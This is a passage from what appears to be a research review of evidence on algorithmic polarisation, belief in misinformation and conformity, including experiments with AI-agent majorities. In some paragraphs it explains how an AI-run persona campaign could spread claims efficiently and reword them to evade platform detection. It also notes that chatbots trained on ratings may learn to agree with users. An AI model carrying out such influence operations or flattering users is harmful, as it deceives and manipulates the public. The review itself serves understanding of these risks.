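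The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. It also weakens the finding about attitudes, though to a lesser degree. The experiment used an unusually clean algorithmic feed as its comparison, so it could have missed harm that the ordinary algorithm does. *Science*, which had published the paper, said in an editorial that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal story reposted by Slashdot (*Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*).

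Bagchi and colleagues also warned that a company that knows researchers are studying it could adjust its algorithm to look better. They gave no evidence that Meta did so in 2020, and the fear of unrest after the election is enough to explain the changes. But outside researchers still don't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what they did. Preregistration, which the team had used, doesn't help when the company can change the algorithm under study without telling anyone.

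### A YouTube-like site with slanted recommendations

What a platform offers and what viewers want normally influence each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. To separate them, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments on two political issues, with just under 9,000 participants in all, people chose what to watch from recommendations that the researchers had made either politically balanced or slanted. The slanted ones imitated filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", in which each video leads to more extreme ones.

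The slanted recommendations had no detectable short-term polarising effect on people's policy attitudes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say algorithms polarise the public. That is fair for the popular claim that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers, but it would be too strong for claims about years of viewing or about a few vulnerable people, which they say they can't rule out. They also acknowledge practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

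### Reranking hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, later published in *Science*), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how hostile a feed was and did find an effect. They didn't need X's permission because participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed before it appeared on the screen. A large language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as polarising and made up about a tenth of an average feed.

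The study took place during the 2024 US election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants had an unaltered feed for three days, followed by a seven-day treatment period. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added polarising posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

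Participants then rated their feelings towards people in the other party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be fragile. The evidence is stronger because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants (74%) hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

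Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts with 3 to 3.6 years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The comparison makes two degrees easier to picture, but the shift was measured the day after a week-long treatment, while the national trend has persisted. Nobody knows whether a second week of treatment would have added another two degrees or nothing.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

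Gauthier and colleagues recorded what people saw and also ran a seven-week experiment with 4,965 active X users in the United States. In 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. About three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stick to it, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

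Switching the algorithm on moved political views to the right. On an index of questions about policy and current events, people who switched were 0.12 SD more conservative than similar people who stayed with the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinion on an issue is evenly split, a shift of that size moves about 5 people in 100 from one side to the other. People who switched were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change.

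Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on the same index, which differed by less than 0.02 SD between people who gave up the algorithmic feed and people who kept it. This part of the experiment was about three times larger than the other, so a small sample is not a good explanation for the null result.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Going back to a chronological feed would therefore not have removed the algorithm's influence, because people who had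 switched it on had started following accounts it had shown them.

Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately turned the algorithm off before the study differed from people who accepted the default. They were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

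### Why the results can all be true

Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* collected other researchers' reactions to Piccardi and colleagues' paper. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist, thought the results directly challenged the Meta study. Walter Quattrociocchi, also a computer scientist, thought they helped reconcile the conflicting evidence, because changing how much people see of each political side often has little effect, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable one.

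Quattrociocchi's reading fits the experiments better, because the researchers changed different things and often measured different outcomes:

| Experiment | What changed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm switched off on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Political slant of video recommendations | Short-term | None detected |
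| Piccardi and colleagues | Amount of hostile political content on X | 7 days | About 2 degrees in feelings towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on, on X | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD on policy and current events, none on affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off, on X | 7 weeks | None detected |

Both teams that switched an algorithm off, on different platforms and three years apart, found no effect. The Meta researchers didn't test switching an algorithm on for people who had been using a feed without one, so their null result doesn't conflict with the shift in opinions on X when the algorithm was switched on. Affective polarisation changed only when Piccardi and colleagues singled out the posts most likely to affect it, not when researchers swapped one whole feed for another. Opinions about a war or a criminal investigation are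 probably easier to shift in seven weeks than loyalty to a party.

X under Elon Musk in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020, and a similar experiment on another site might find a shift to the left or no shift. Some of the positive results may be partly luck. Both experiments on X were preregistered, but the effects are small, and their exact size will be uncertain until another team repeats the experiments.

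### How long the changes last

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw more polarising posts reported about 5 points more anger and 4 points more sadness, out of 100, in short surveys inside the feed. The effect on emotions was no longer significant in the final survey. The change in feelings towards the other party was still present a day after the treatment ended, but the experiment did not measure it after that.

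Gauthier and colleagues have the best evidence of a lasting effect, though it is clearer for what people see than for what they think. People kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, and those accounts kept posting. But nobody returned the people who had switched the algorithm on to a chronological feed and asked for their opinions months later. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, but this was tested on different people, most of whom had presumably used it for some time. Their views may have stayed the same because the algorithm's influence had lasted, or because it had never influenced them much.

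Experiments in which people leave a platform completely can partly test whether followed accounts have a lasting influence, since leaving also removes those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such experiments. In one, giving up Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In the other, giving it up before the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. These results are compatible with a lasting influence from followed accounts, but also with many other explanations, because someone who leaves Facebook loses far more than the posts an algorithm led them to.

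### What remains of the filter-bubble claim

There is little support for the strong version of Pariser's thesis, in which algorithms isolate most people from opposing views and polarize them. Most people get their news from a mix of sources, and attitudes didn't measurably change when researchers made recommendations more one-sided or feeds less one-sided. Anyone whose threat model depends on an audience cut off from rebuttal should specify that audience. A few percent of the public in most of the countries studied, and somewhat more in the United States, would fit that description, and many of them chose their own sources.

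Ranking can still affect opinion without putting anyone in a filter bubble. X's algorithm moved some views by about 0.12 standard deviations while showing Democrats more conservative posts than they would otherwise have seen. A platform's owner could use that kind of influence deliberately, and users might not notice. An outside operator can't set the ranking, but can post the kind of content it promotes. In 2023, X's algorithm promoted posts from activists more than posts from news organisations, so it might have helped fake accounts posing as activists. If real users had followed those accounts, the accounts would have kept an audience even after the algorithm stopped recommending them.

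## How readily people believe false information

People who see a false story may not believe it, and those who do may not act on it. People who warn about misinformation often quote the number of people it reaches as if it were the number whose behaviour it changes. If an influence campaign reaches 10% of a country's voters, 20% of those voters believe its claim, and 5% of the believers act on it, the campaign has changed the behaviour of one voter in a thousand.

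Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on belief in false information and have decent records of what people see in a few Western countries, but they have seldom measured behaviour directly.

### Telling true news from false

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries, most of them in Europe or the United States. In a typical experiment, participants see about 20 headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers have rated false, and say how accurate each one is.

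Discernment is the average rating of the true headlines minus the average rating of the false ones. Someone who believes every headline, or none, scores zero. Pfänder and Altay also calculated whether people's mistakes lean towards belief or doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raw ratings averaged 0.60 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones, so discernment was 0.24. Perfect ratings would have been 1 and 0, so participants were off by 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news, a slight lean towards doubt.

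Pfänder and Altay weighted the studies, converted the results to standard deviations, and estimated discernment at 1.12 SD and the lean towards doubt at 0.32 SD. Where they had data on individuals, 80% of people gave true news a higher average accuracy rating than false news. Participants could tell true from false about equally well whether or not the news suited their politics, but they rated news that didn't suit them as less accurate, whether it was true or false.

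People who do well in these tests may still share false information online. Adults over 65 are better than younger adults at telling true headlines from false ones, yet they see and share more false information on social media, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025).

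An effect of 1.12 SD corresponds to a correlation of about .49, and Funder and Ozer warned that published correlations above .40 are usually gross overestimates. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the size of this effect, because 298 of the 303 estimates were positive and most of the samples were large. The choice of headlines is a more likely explanation.

### How the choice of headlines shapes the result

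Most of the researchers took their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, then picked true headlines to go with them. Both choices affect the result, so the same readers could look sceptical in one experiment and gullible in another. If one researcher chooses outlandish false stories and surprising true ones, readers might rate the false stories at 0.2 and the true ones at 0.6. Discernment is then 0.4, and the readers look sceptical because they are off by 0.4 on true news and only 0.2 on false news. If another researcher chooses routine-sounding false stories and dull true ones, the same readers might rate the false stories at 0.5 and the true ones at 0.7. Discernment drops to 0.2, and the readers look gullible because they are off by 0.5 on false news and only 0.3 on true news.

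In three of the 67 papers, researchers avoided this problem by collecting headlines automatically as news outlets published them and having people rate them soon afterwards. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, showed lower discernment than average and leaned towards belief. Pfänder and Altay accept that the lean towards doubt probably depends on which false news researchers select. The finding that people can tell true news from false is more robust. The three papers supplied 53 of the review's 303 estimates, and only five of the 303 weren't positive, so at least 48 of the 53 were.

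New headlines represent an influence campaign's posts better than famous false stories do, because nobody has fact-checked the posts yet. Participants may already have heard that a famous story is false, and Pfänder and Altay can't rule out that earlier fact-checking explains some of the discernment they found. The experiments may also overstate discernment because they ask people to judge accuracy, which people might not think about while scrolling.

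Much misleading content doesn't fit the test. The data-centre campaign that OpenAI exposed put its comments beside links to genuine news stories. van der Linden and colleagues give the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline reporting that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. A participant who rated the headline as accurate would have been right, but nobody had evidence that the vaccine had caused the death. The story became the most shared on Facebook in early 2021, and van der Linden and colleagues cite an estimate that it did far more damage to attitudes towards vaccination than fact-checked misinformation did.

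Doubting true news can do damage too. Suppose someone sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and rejects 40% of the true ones and believes 36% of the false ones. That person wrongly rejects 38 true stories and wrongly believes about two false ones. Pfänder and Altay therefore suspect that excessive doubt harms the accuracy of people's beliefs more than gullibility does. An operator could exploit this doubt without convincing anyone of a particular story. *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes misinformation that works by wearing down shared standards of truth and spreading distrust.

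### The illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. In the standard experiment on this illusory truth effect, participants first read a list of statements, usually trivia that few of them would know to be true or false. Many do an unrelated task at the same time, such as rating how interesting each statement is. Later they judge how true some of the same statements are, mixed with new ones. The effect is the difference between the ratings of repeated and new statements.

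The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement more believable is that people process familiar statements more easily and mistake the ease for a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, so the statement seems to fit better with what people already know.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) analysed 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found significant results in 96% of studies, which gave reason to expect publication bias. In the new analysis, less precise studies tended to report larger effects. After statistical correction for this pattern, the effect was 0.37 SD. If people are evenly split on a statement, a shift of that size moves about 14 in 100 people from disbelief to belief.

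Most of that evidence comes from trivia. For news headlines the effect was 0.17 SD, or about 7 people in 100, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.34. When participants had to judge whether statements were true the first time they saw them, the effect across all materials fell to 0.10 SD and was no longer clearly different from zero. Some of the studies suggest that judging statements at first sight stops protecting people after about two days.

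As a rough comparison, the 0.17 SD effect of repetition is about 15% of the 1.12 SD by which people rate true headlines above false ones, so repeating a false headline closes only a small part of that gap. Repetition also increases belief in true statements about as much as in false ones, so it makes people worse informed only if they see the false ones more often.

*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) measured the effect immediately, a day, a week and a month after people first saw the statements. The effect appeared at all four intervals but shrank as the delay grew. Ye and colleagues compared results across studies and found an effect of 0.46 SD without a delay and 0.25 SD after more than a week, but that gap could be due to chance or to other differences between the studies. Henderson and colleagues' result is more informative because they varied the delay within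 one preregistered experiment.

Each time a claim is repeated, belief in it tends to rise by less. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising, but van der Linden and colleagues report that the first few exposures account for the largest increases. An operator with thousands of AI personas would therefore gain more by showing a claim a few times to many people than by showing it hundreds of times to the same people. AI can also reword a claim each time so that platforms don't detect the copying. Rewording probably wouldn't weaken the effect, since the effect was at least as large as with exact repetition in the 16 estimates where the meaning was repeated in different words.

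Knowledge gives people limited protection against the effect of repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) reports experiments that found this effect. But repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and it can reduce belief when people distrust the source. When participants were given a sign at the first exposure that a statement was false, they later rated it as slightly less true than a new statement, by 0.18 SD. Signs that the source was unreliable were among those that worked, although Ye and colleagues had only 16 estimates for them.

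Those signs were much clearer than anything on a social media feed. In one design, participants learned that every statement in a female voice was false. Real readers have to notice that a source is unreliable and remember this when they see the claim again, and fake accounts are designed to keep them from noticing. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

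### How much false content people see

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that large numbers reported without a total for comparison have misled the public. Facebook said that content from Russia's Internet Research Agency might have reached 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but that content made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds. Untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the same election, and fake news sites made up about 0.1% of Americans' media consumption when television is included. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

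The typical person sees even less than these averages suggest. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. In another study, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Budak and colleagues think most heavy consumers already hold strong views and look for this material.

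Most of these studies classify whole websites instead of individual articles, so they count true stories on untrustworthy sites as false and miss the false stories that reputable sites sometimes publish. They also mostly predate cheap AI-generated text and cover the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse in other countries, where platforms have invested less in moderation and researchers have less data.

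*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) links what 1,496 American Twitter users thought, as measured in several surveys during 2016, to the posts that appeared in their timelines. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user received about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Most of the Russian posts reached users through retweets by ordinary accounts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

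Eady and colleagues then checked whether people who had received more Russian posts changed their opinions more. They found no meaningful relationship with views on election issues, with how far apart people thought the candidates were, or with votes. Since failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, they also calculated that their data could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation.

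A shift of 0.2 SD would move about 8 people in 100 on an evenly split issue, so that limit is less reassuring than it sounds. But the actual estimates were much smaller, around 0.05 SD, and those for opinions didn't favour Trump. The study was also observational, so people who received many Russian posts may have differed from the others in ways that hid an effect. The most exposed 1% of the sample was only about 15 people, far too few to show reliably what very heavy exposure does.

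The Twitter data can't show whether Schroeder and colleagues are right that AI could make a campaign like Russia's work better. The people who saw the most Russian posts were already likely to support Trump, so nobody knows how the same posts would have affected a large number of undecided voters.

### Mercier's theory and Maynard's reply

In the 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a general explanation for results like these. He argues that humans evolved to be careful about what others tell them, because a species that believed anything would have been easy to exploit. In his account, people compare a message with what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent, means well and has been right before. Mercier collected evidence that propaganda, advertising and religious missions have mostly failed to change minds on a large scale.

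Mercier doesn't claim these checks always work. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* recounts how a well-dressed stranger once got 20 euros out of Mercier by posing as a doctor who was late for an urgent appointment and had left his wallet at home.

Much of the evidence fits this theory. People rate true news as more accurate than false news, judge claims that conflict with their politics more harshly, and believe repeated claims less when they know the source is bad. The illusory truth effect fits less well, since repetition is a poor reason to believe something, but the effect is small for news. The studies of fresh headlines are a bigger problem for anyone who takes the theory to mean that people usually err towards doubt.

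Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, accepts that people's defences against false information generally work, but asks whether they work on chatbots. When a person explains a difficult subject fluently, the fluency is a sign of knowledge because it is hard to fake. Patient help is a sign of goodwill because it takes the helper's time. A chatbot is fluent and helpful with almost no effort, and it is just as fluent when it is wrong. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because they are genuine but don't indicate knowledge or goodwill as they would in a human.

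Advertising is also full of signals that take little effort to produce, and people have learned to discount them. Maynard thinks chatbots are different because their answers look as if they took effort, respond to the user's own question and come without an obvious motive such as a sale. People's defences may be weaker still because they can ask the chatbot whether an argument is any good instead of checking it themselves, and because developers train chatbots on human ratings, which can teach them to agree with the user. Maynard's argument is about chatbots that are meant to be helpful, so it doesn't assume that anyone intends to manipulate users.

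Maynard presents this as a hypothesis and expects it to fail when users stay alert because they have been warned about the chatbot, know the subject well, compare its answers with other sources, or keep catching its mistakes. People learned to distrust advertisements, and they may also learn to judge chatbots.

The argument also mostly concerns how people judge a source. It gives less reason to think that they will stop comparing claims with what they already believe. If a fluent chatbot tells a lifelong Democrat that Democrats are corrupt, that person will still compare the claim with their existing beliefs. The risk seems greatest on subjects where users have few beliefs, which are also the subjects they are most likely to ask about.

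Evidence that chatbots persuade people would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because a chatbot might persuade by giving good reasons, which should change a careful listener's mind. A better experiment would measure discernment, or how well people tell true claims from false ones. Researchers could have a chatbot and a human expert make the same true and false claims, equally fluently, to people who know which of the two they are talking to. If Maynard is right, people should reject the false claims less often when they come from the chatbot. Equal rejection rates would be evidence against the hypothesis.

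Maynard suggests several tests to help isolate the mechanism. Researchers could add hesitation and expressions of doubt to a chatbot's answers and see whether people believe them less. They could check whether users notice flattery from a chatbot less often than the same flattery from a person. They could also follow users for months to see whether experience makes them more or less careful. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable, because they use chatbots more and are better at finding reasons for what they already think, but concedes that nobody has tested this directly.

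### The dispute over harm

Researchers who agree on most of these facts still disagree about how much harm misinformation does. Budak and colleagues think that public debate overstates it. Their best arguments are that exposure is low and concentrated, and that we lack good causal evidence that false content on social media has changed mass opinion. They still see a risk of real-world harm, which they think is greatest in the small groups that consume the most misinformation, and they want platforms to concentrate on those groups.

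Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reply that misinformation is not rare under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it affects important beliefs and behaviour. On the first point, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, explain that counting visits to fake news sites misses misleading stories from ordinary outlets and politicians, as well as false narratives that spread from fake news sites into mainstream coverage.

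The *Chicago Tribune* headline shows that this objection is serious. But a wider definition is harder to apply, because deciding what is misleading takes more judgment than deciding what is false. A count that includes every slanted story will also be large without showing that the additional stories do much harm.

The evidence that misinformation influences people is weaker for actions than for beliefs. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation typically has very large effects on specific beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on what people intend to do. In one randomised trial, five social media posts with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines slightly reduced the number of people in Britain and the United States who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. Few studies measure behaviour itself.

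The strongest evidence on behaviour comes from natural experiments. A cable channel's number varies between American towns for reasons unrelated to local politics, and people watch a channel more when its number is lower. Researchers used this variation to estimate the effect of Fox News and found that watching it reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In Italy, media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine lowered childhood vaccination rates.

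Both studies show that media coverage can change what people do. Budak and colleagues find little exposure to obscure websites and fake accounts, which neither study examines, so the two sides' best evidence is compatible. False or misleading claims most clearly affect behaviour when they come from sources with a large audience that trusts them. A popular chatbot already has such an audience, but an AI-run campaign would have to build one or get its claims into outlets that have one.

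In the latest exchange, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation is a symptom* (2026) that deeper problems such as mistrust and polarisation explain both why people accept false claims and why they behave as they do. For example, someone who distrusts doctors may refuse a vaccine and then adopt the claim that it causes autism to justify refusing. Altay and Mercier agree that misinformation shapes the particular false beliefs people hold and that nobody should ignore it. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (2026) that misinformation can also deepen the mistrust that makes people accept it.

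If Altay and Mercier are right, giving mistrustful people more AI-generated falsehoods would change what they say more than what they do. The Italian study counts against the strongest version of their view, because vaccination fell in response to the coverage itself. The study doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the same claim would have had any effect if it had come only from sources most parents had never heard of.

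## Conformity, social proof and compliance techniques

The fake-consensus scenario in Schroeder and colleagues' swarm paper depends on at least a weak form of social proof. The classic evidence for social proof comes from 1950s laboratory experiments in which people gave plainly wrong answers after everyone else in the room had given them.

Conformity experiments have held up better than much of social psychology, but they mostly measured what people said aloud in front of a group. A fake majority online has to change what people think when they are alone.

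### Asch's line experiments

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Solomon Asch (1955) described an experiment in which seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and matched a line with one of three others, calling out their answers in turn. All but one were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student answered after hearing nearly everyone else.

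People who judged the lines on their own made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a wrong majority made mistakes in 36.8% of their answers. About a quarter of these students never went along with the majority, and some did nearly every time.

A single opponent had little effect, with 3.6% of answers wrong. Two opponents raised the figure to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger majorities of up to 15 added little more.

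The majority's unanimity mattered far more than its size. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, students made a quarter as many mistakes. Even when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, the error rate still fell to 9%. If an ally gave correct answers for six rounds and then joined the majority, students yielded about as often as if they had never had an ally. If he left for an appointment instead, some of his influence remained.

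Asch's interviews with the students afterwards showed that their answers were an unreliable guide to what they believed. Some who had yielded had decided that the group was right, while others hadn't wanted to spoil the results. Many went along even though they suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker. Some students came to believe the majority but kept giving the correct answer because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

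### Replications since the 1950s

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) analysed 133 experiments from 17 countries that used Asch's line task. On average, 25% of answers in the strict replications were wrong, about a third fewer than Asch had found. In American experiments, conformity had declined since the 1950s and was lower when the majority belonged to a different social group from the participant. Conformity was higher in countries that value the group over the individual.

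*Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005), a later analysis of 125 experiments, put the average effect at 0.89 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 0.93. This is not directly comparable to the 0.12 SD by which X's algorithm moved political views, because Bond's figure measures wrong answers and can be large even if nobody changed their mind. Bond divided the difference in the number of wrong answers by the spread among people under pressure, because people who judge the lines alone make almost no mistakes.

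The most informative recent replication is *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), which tested 202 students in Switzerland, each in a room with five confederates. Students answered wrongly 33% of the time when the majority was wrong. The error rate was 25% in a second group that earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Even this small reward reduced conformity, but most of it remained.

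Franzen and Mader also asked the students five political questions. The confederates all answered yes to a question in some sessions and no in others. When they said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when they said the opposite. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and compare it with the errors in the line task, but it is the difference between two groups whose majorities pushed them in opposite directions. No group answered without a majority, but if both majorities had equally large effects, each would account for about 19 points. The students also answered aloud, and the questions were general ones they may have thought little about. They filled in a questionnaire alone afterwards, but it was designed to measure personality and didn't show whether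 they still held the opinions they had expressed.

Researchers have found the conformity effect from Asch's experiment in many countries over seven decades, although it has shrunk somewhat. That is an unusually good record, since about half the papers that Tyner and colleagues retested failed to replicate. It is still uncertain how much of Asch's effect carries over to people reading posts alone.

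### From a room to a screen

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) said his research was about public independence and the lack of it. He distrusted earlier experiments in which people had shifted their opinions after being told, often falsely, what most others thought. He wondered whether their opinions had really changed or they were giving the answers they thought good participants should give.

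In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Normative influence makes people go along with a group to win its approval or avoid ridicule. Informational influence makes them treat the group's answer as evidence of what is true. Deutsch and Gerard expected normative influence to weaken when nobody could identify a person's answer. Someone who reads posts without replying is in roughly that position, so a fake majority would have to influence them mainly by seeming well informed. Normative influence could still affect people who post under their own names, because those who feel outnumbered may keep quiet even if they haven't changed their minds.

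Asch's results do not appear to be entirely normative, because a purely normative effect should disappear when people answer in private. In 15 of the experiments that Bond analysed, the group never learned the participant's answers, yet the effects were broadly as large as in the public ones. In most of these 15, participants sat in separate booths and received false reports of the others' answers, which is fairly close to reading them on a screen.

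The effect also grew more steeply with the size of the majority when people answered in private booths than when they answered publicly. But no majority in those experiments had more than seven members. Extending Bond's straight line to a thousand fake accounts would give an effect of almost 90 standard deviations, so the effect must level off at some point that the experiments don't show.

Hidden answers aren't always sincere either, because the researchers still see them. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out that in private versions of the face-to-face experiment, the confederates answer aloud while only the participant answers in secret, and that this odd arrangement may affect the answers.

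Some older experiments are closer to facing a majority online, because they asked for opinions and the majority wasn't in the room. In one that Bond describes, by Latané and Davis, 1,008 students gave their opinions privately after seeing the supposed views of up to 12 absent people. Each additional person increased the influence, but by less than the one before. In another, with 300 students, the supposed views of four people had an effect, and those of eight or twelve had no greater effect. Asch's suspicion about good participants applies to both experiments.

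There is a little evidence that political opinions change more than superficially. In an experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, people discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Afterwards 38% had changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their view. The experiment had only 58 participants, and the people in the discussion heard arguments as well as feeling pressure. Mallinson and Hatemi also cite an earlier study in which people met a unanimously opposed group, without any discussion, and the change in their political attitudes persisted afterwards.

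Asch's experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a fake online majority in one respect, because few online majorities are unanimous. If one dissenter removes most of the pressure in a classroom, one visible objection in a comment thread might have a similar effect. But Asch's dissenters supported students who could already see the right answer, whereas a reader who doesn't know why electricity bills are rising may not know which side to believe.

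The line task may understate influence on such a reader. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues that Franzen and Mader describe, rewarding accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The experiment had only 90 participants, so the contrast might have been partly luck, but Bhanot and Williamson found a similar effect of rewards in a larger online experiment. They showed 391 people the most popular answer beside each of 60 trivia questions, and people chose that answer more often when they could earn money for being right. People who don't know the answer and want to get it right have good reason to follow others, even online, where there is nobody in the room to please.

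### Majorities made of AI agents

In 2026 several research teams tested how people respond when the majority consists of AI systems. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss a factual claim and a question of values with three chatbots in a group chat. All three chatbots disagreed with some participants throughout. With others, only one disagreed, and with the rest, one disagreed at first and the other two joined it later.

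On the factual claim, people who faced three opposing chatbots from the start changed their answers more than people who watched the chatbots switch sides gradually. The difference was medium to large, about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations. On the values question, the differences were small and inconsistent.

The comparison counts movement in either direction, so a participant who moved away from the chatbots' view counts the same as one who moved toward it. When Lee and Lee accounted for direction, the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .052). The experiment also had no group that considered the questions without chatbots. Three opposing chatbots give more opposing arguments than one does, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of chatbots from the effect of hearing more reasons. Some participants became surer of their original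 view, often because the chatbots sounded repetitive or scripted, which made participants suspect coordination.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used questions with known answers. In their main experiment, conducted online in Japanese, 260 people predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered once, read advice from one, three or five AI models, and answered again. Each model was right 70% of the time.

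When three models unanimously contradicted a participant's prediction about income, the participant switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when the models split two to one. The figures were 56% and 28% for reoffending, and 63% and 35% for dating. As in Asch's experiments, one dissenter made a large difference, and adding advisers didn't consistently make people rely on them more.

Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because models that agree are more likely to be right, but people also followed panels that were wrong. On the income task, participants who started with the correct answer kept it only 21% of the time when a unanimous panel disagreed with them, compared with 60% when the panel was split. They reported little pressure, with average ratings of at most 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Informational influence therefore probably explains more of the switching than normative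 influence.

Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control which cases the models agreed on. The models may have agreed more often on clear cases, where participants would have been more willing to switch anyway, so unanimity may account for only part of the gap.

In both experiments, the majority was openly artificial, whereas fake accounts pass for people, which could change how much influence they have. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people in an experiment were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they judged to be an AI, but more willing when the expression was close to the group's norm. People who mistook an AI for a human would presumably not show that resistance. However, participants judged whether their partners were AIs in a questionnaire after the experiment, and may have guessed "AI" for partners whose contributions they already disliked.

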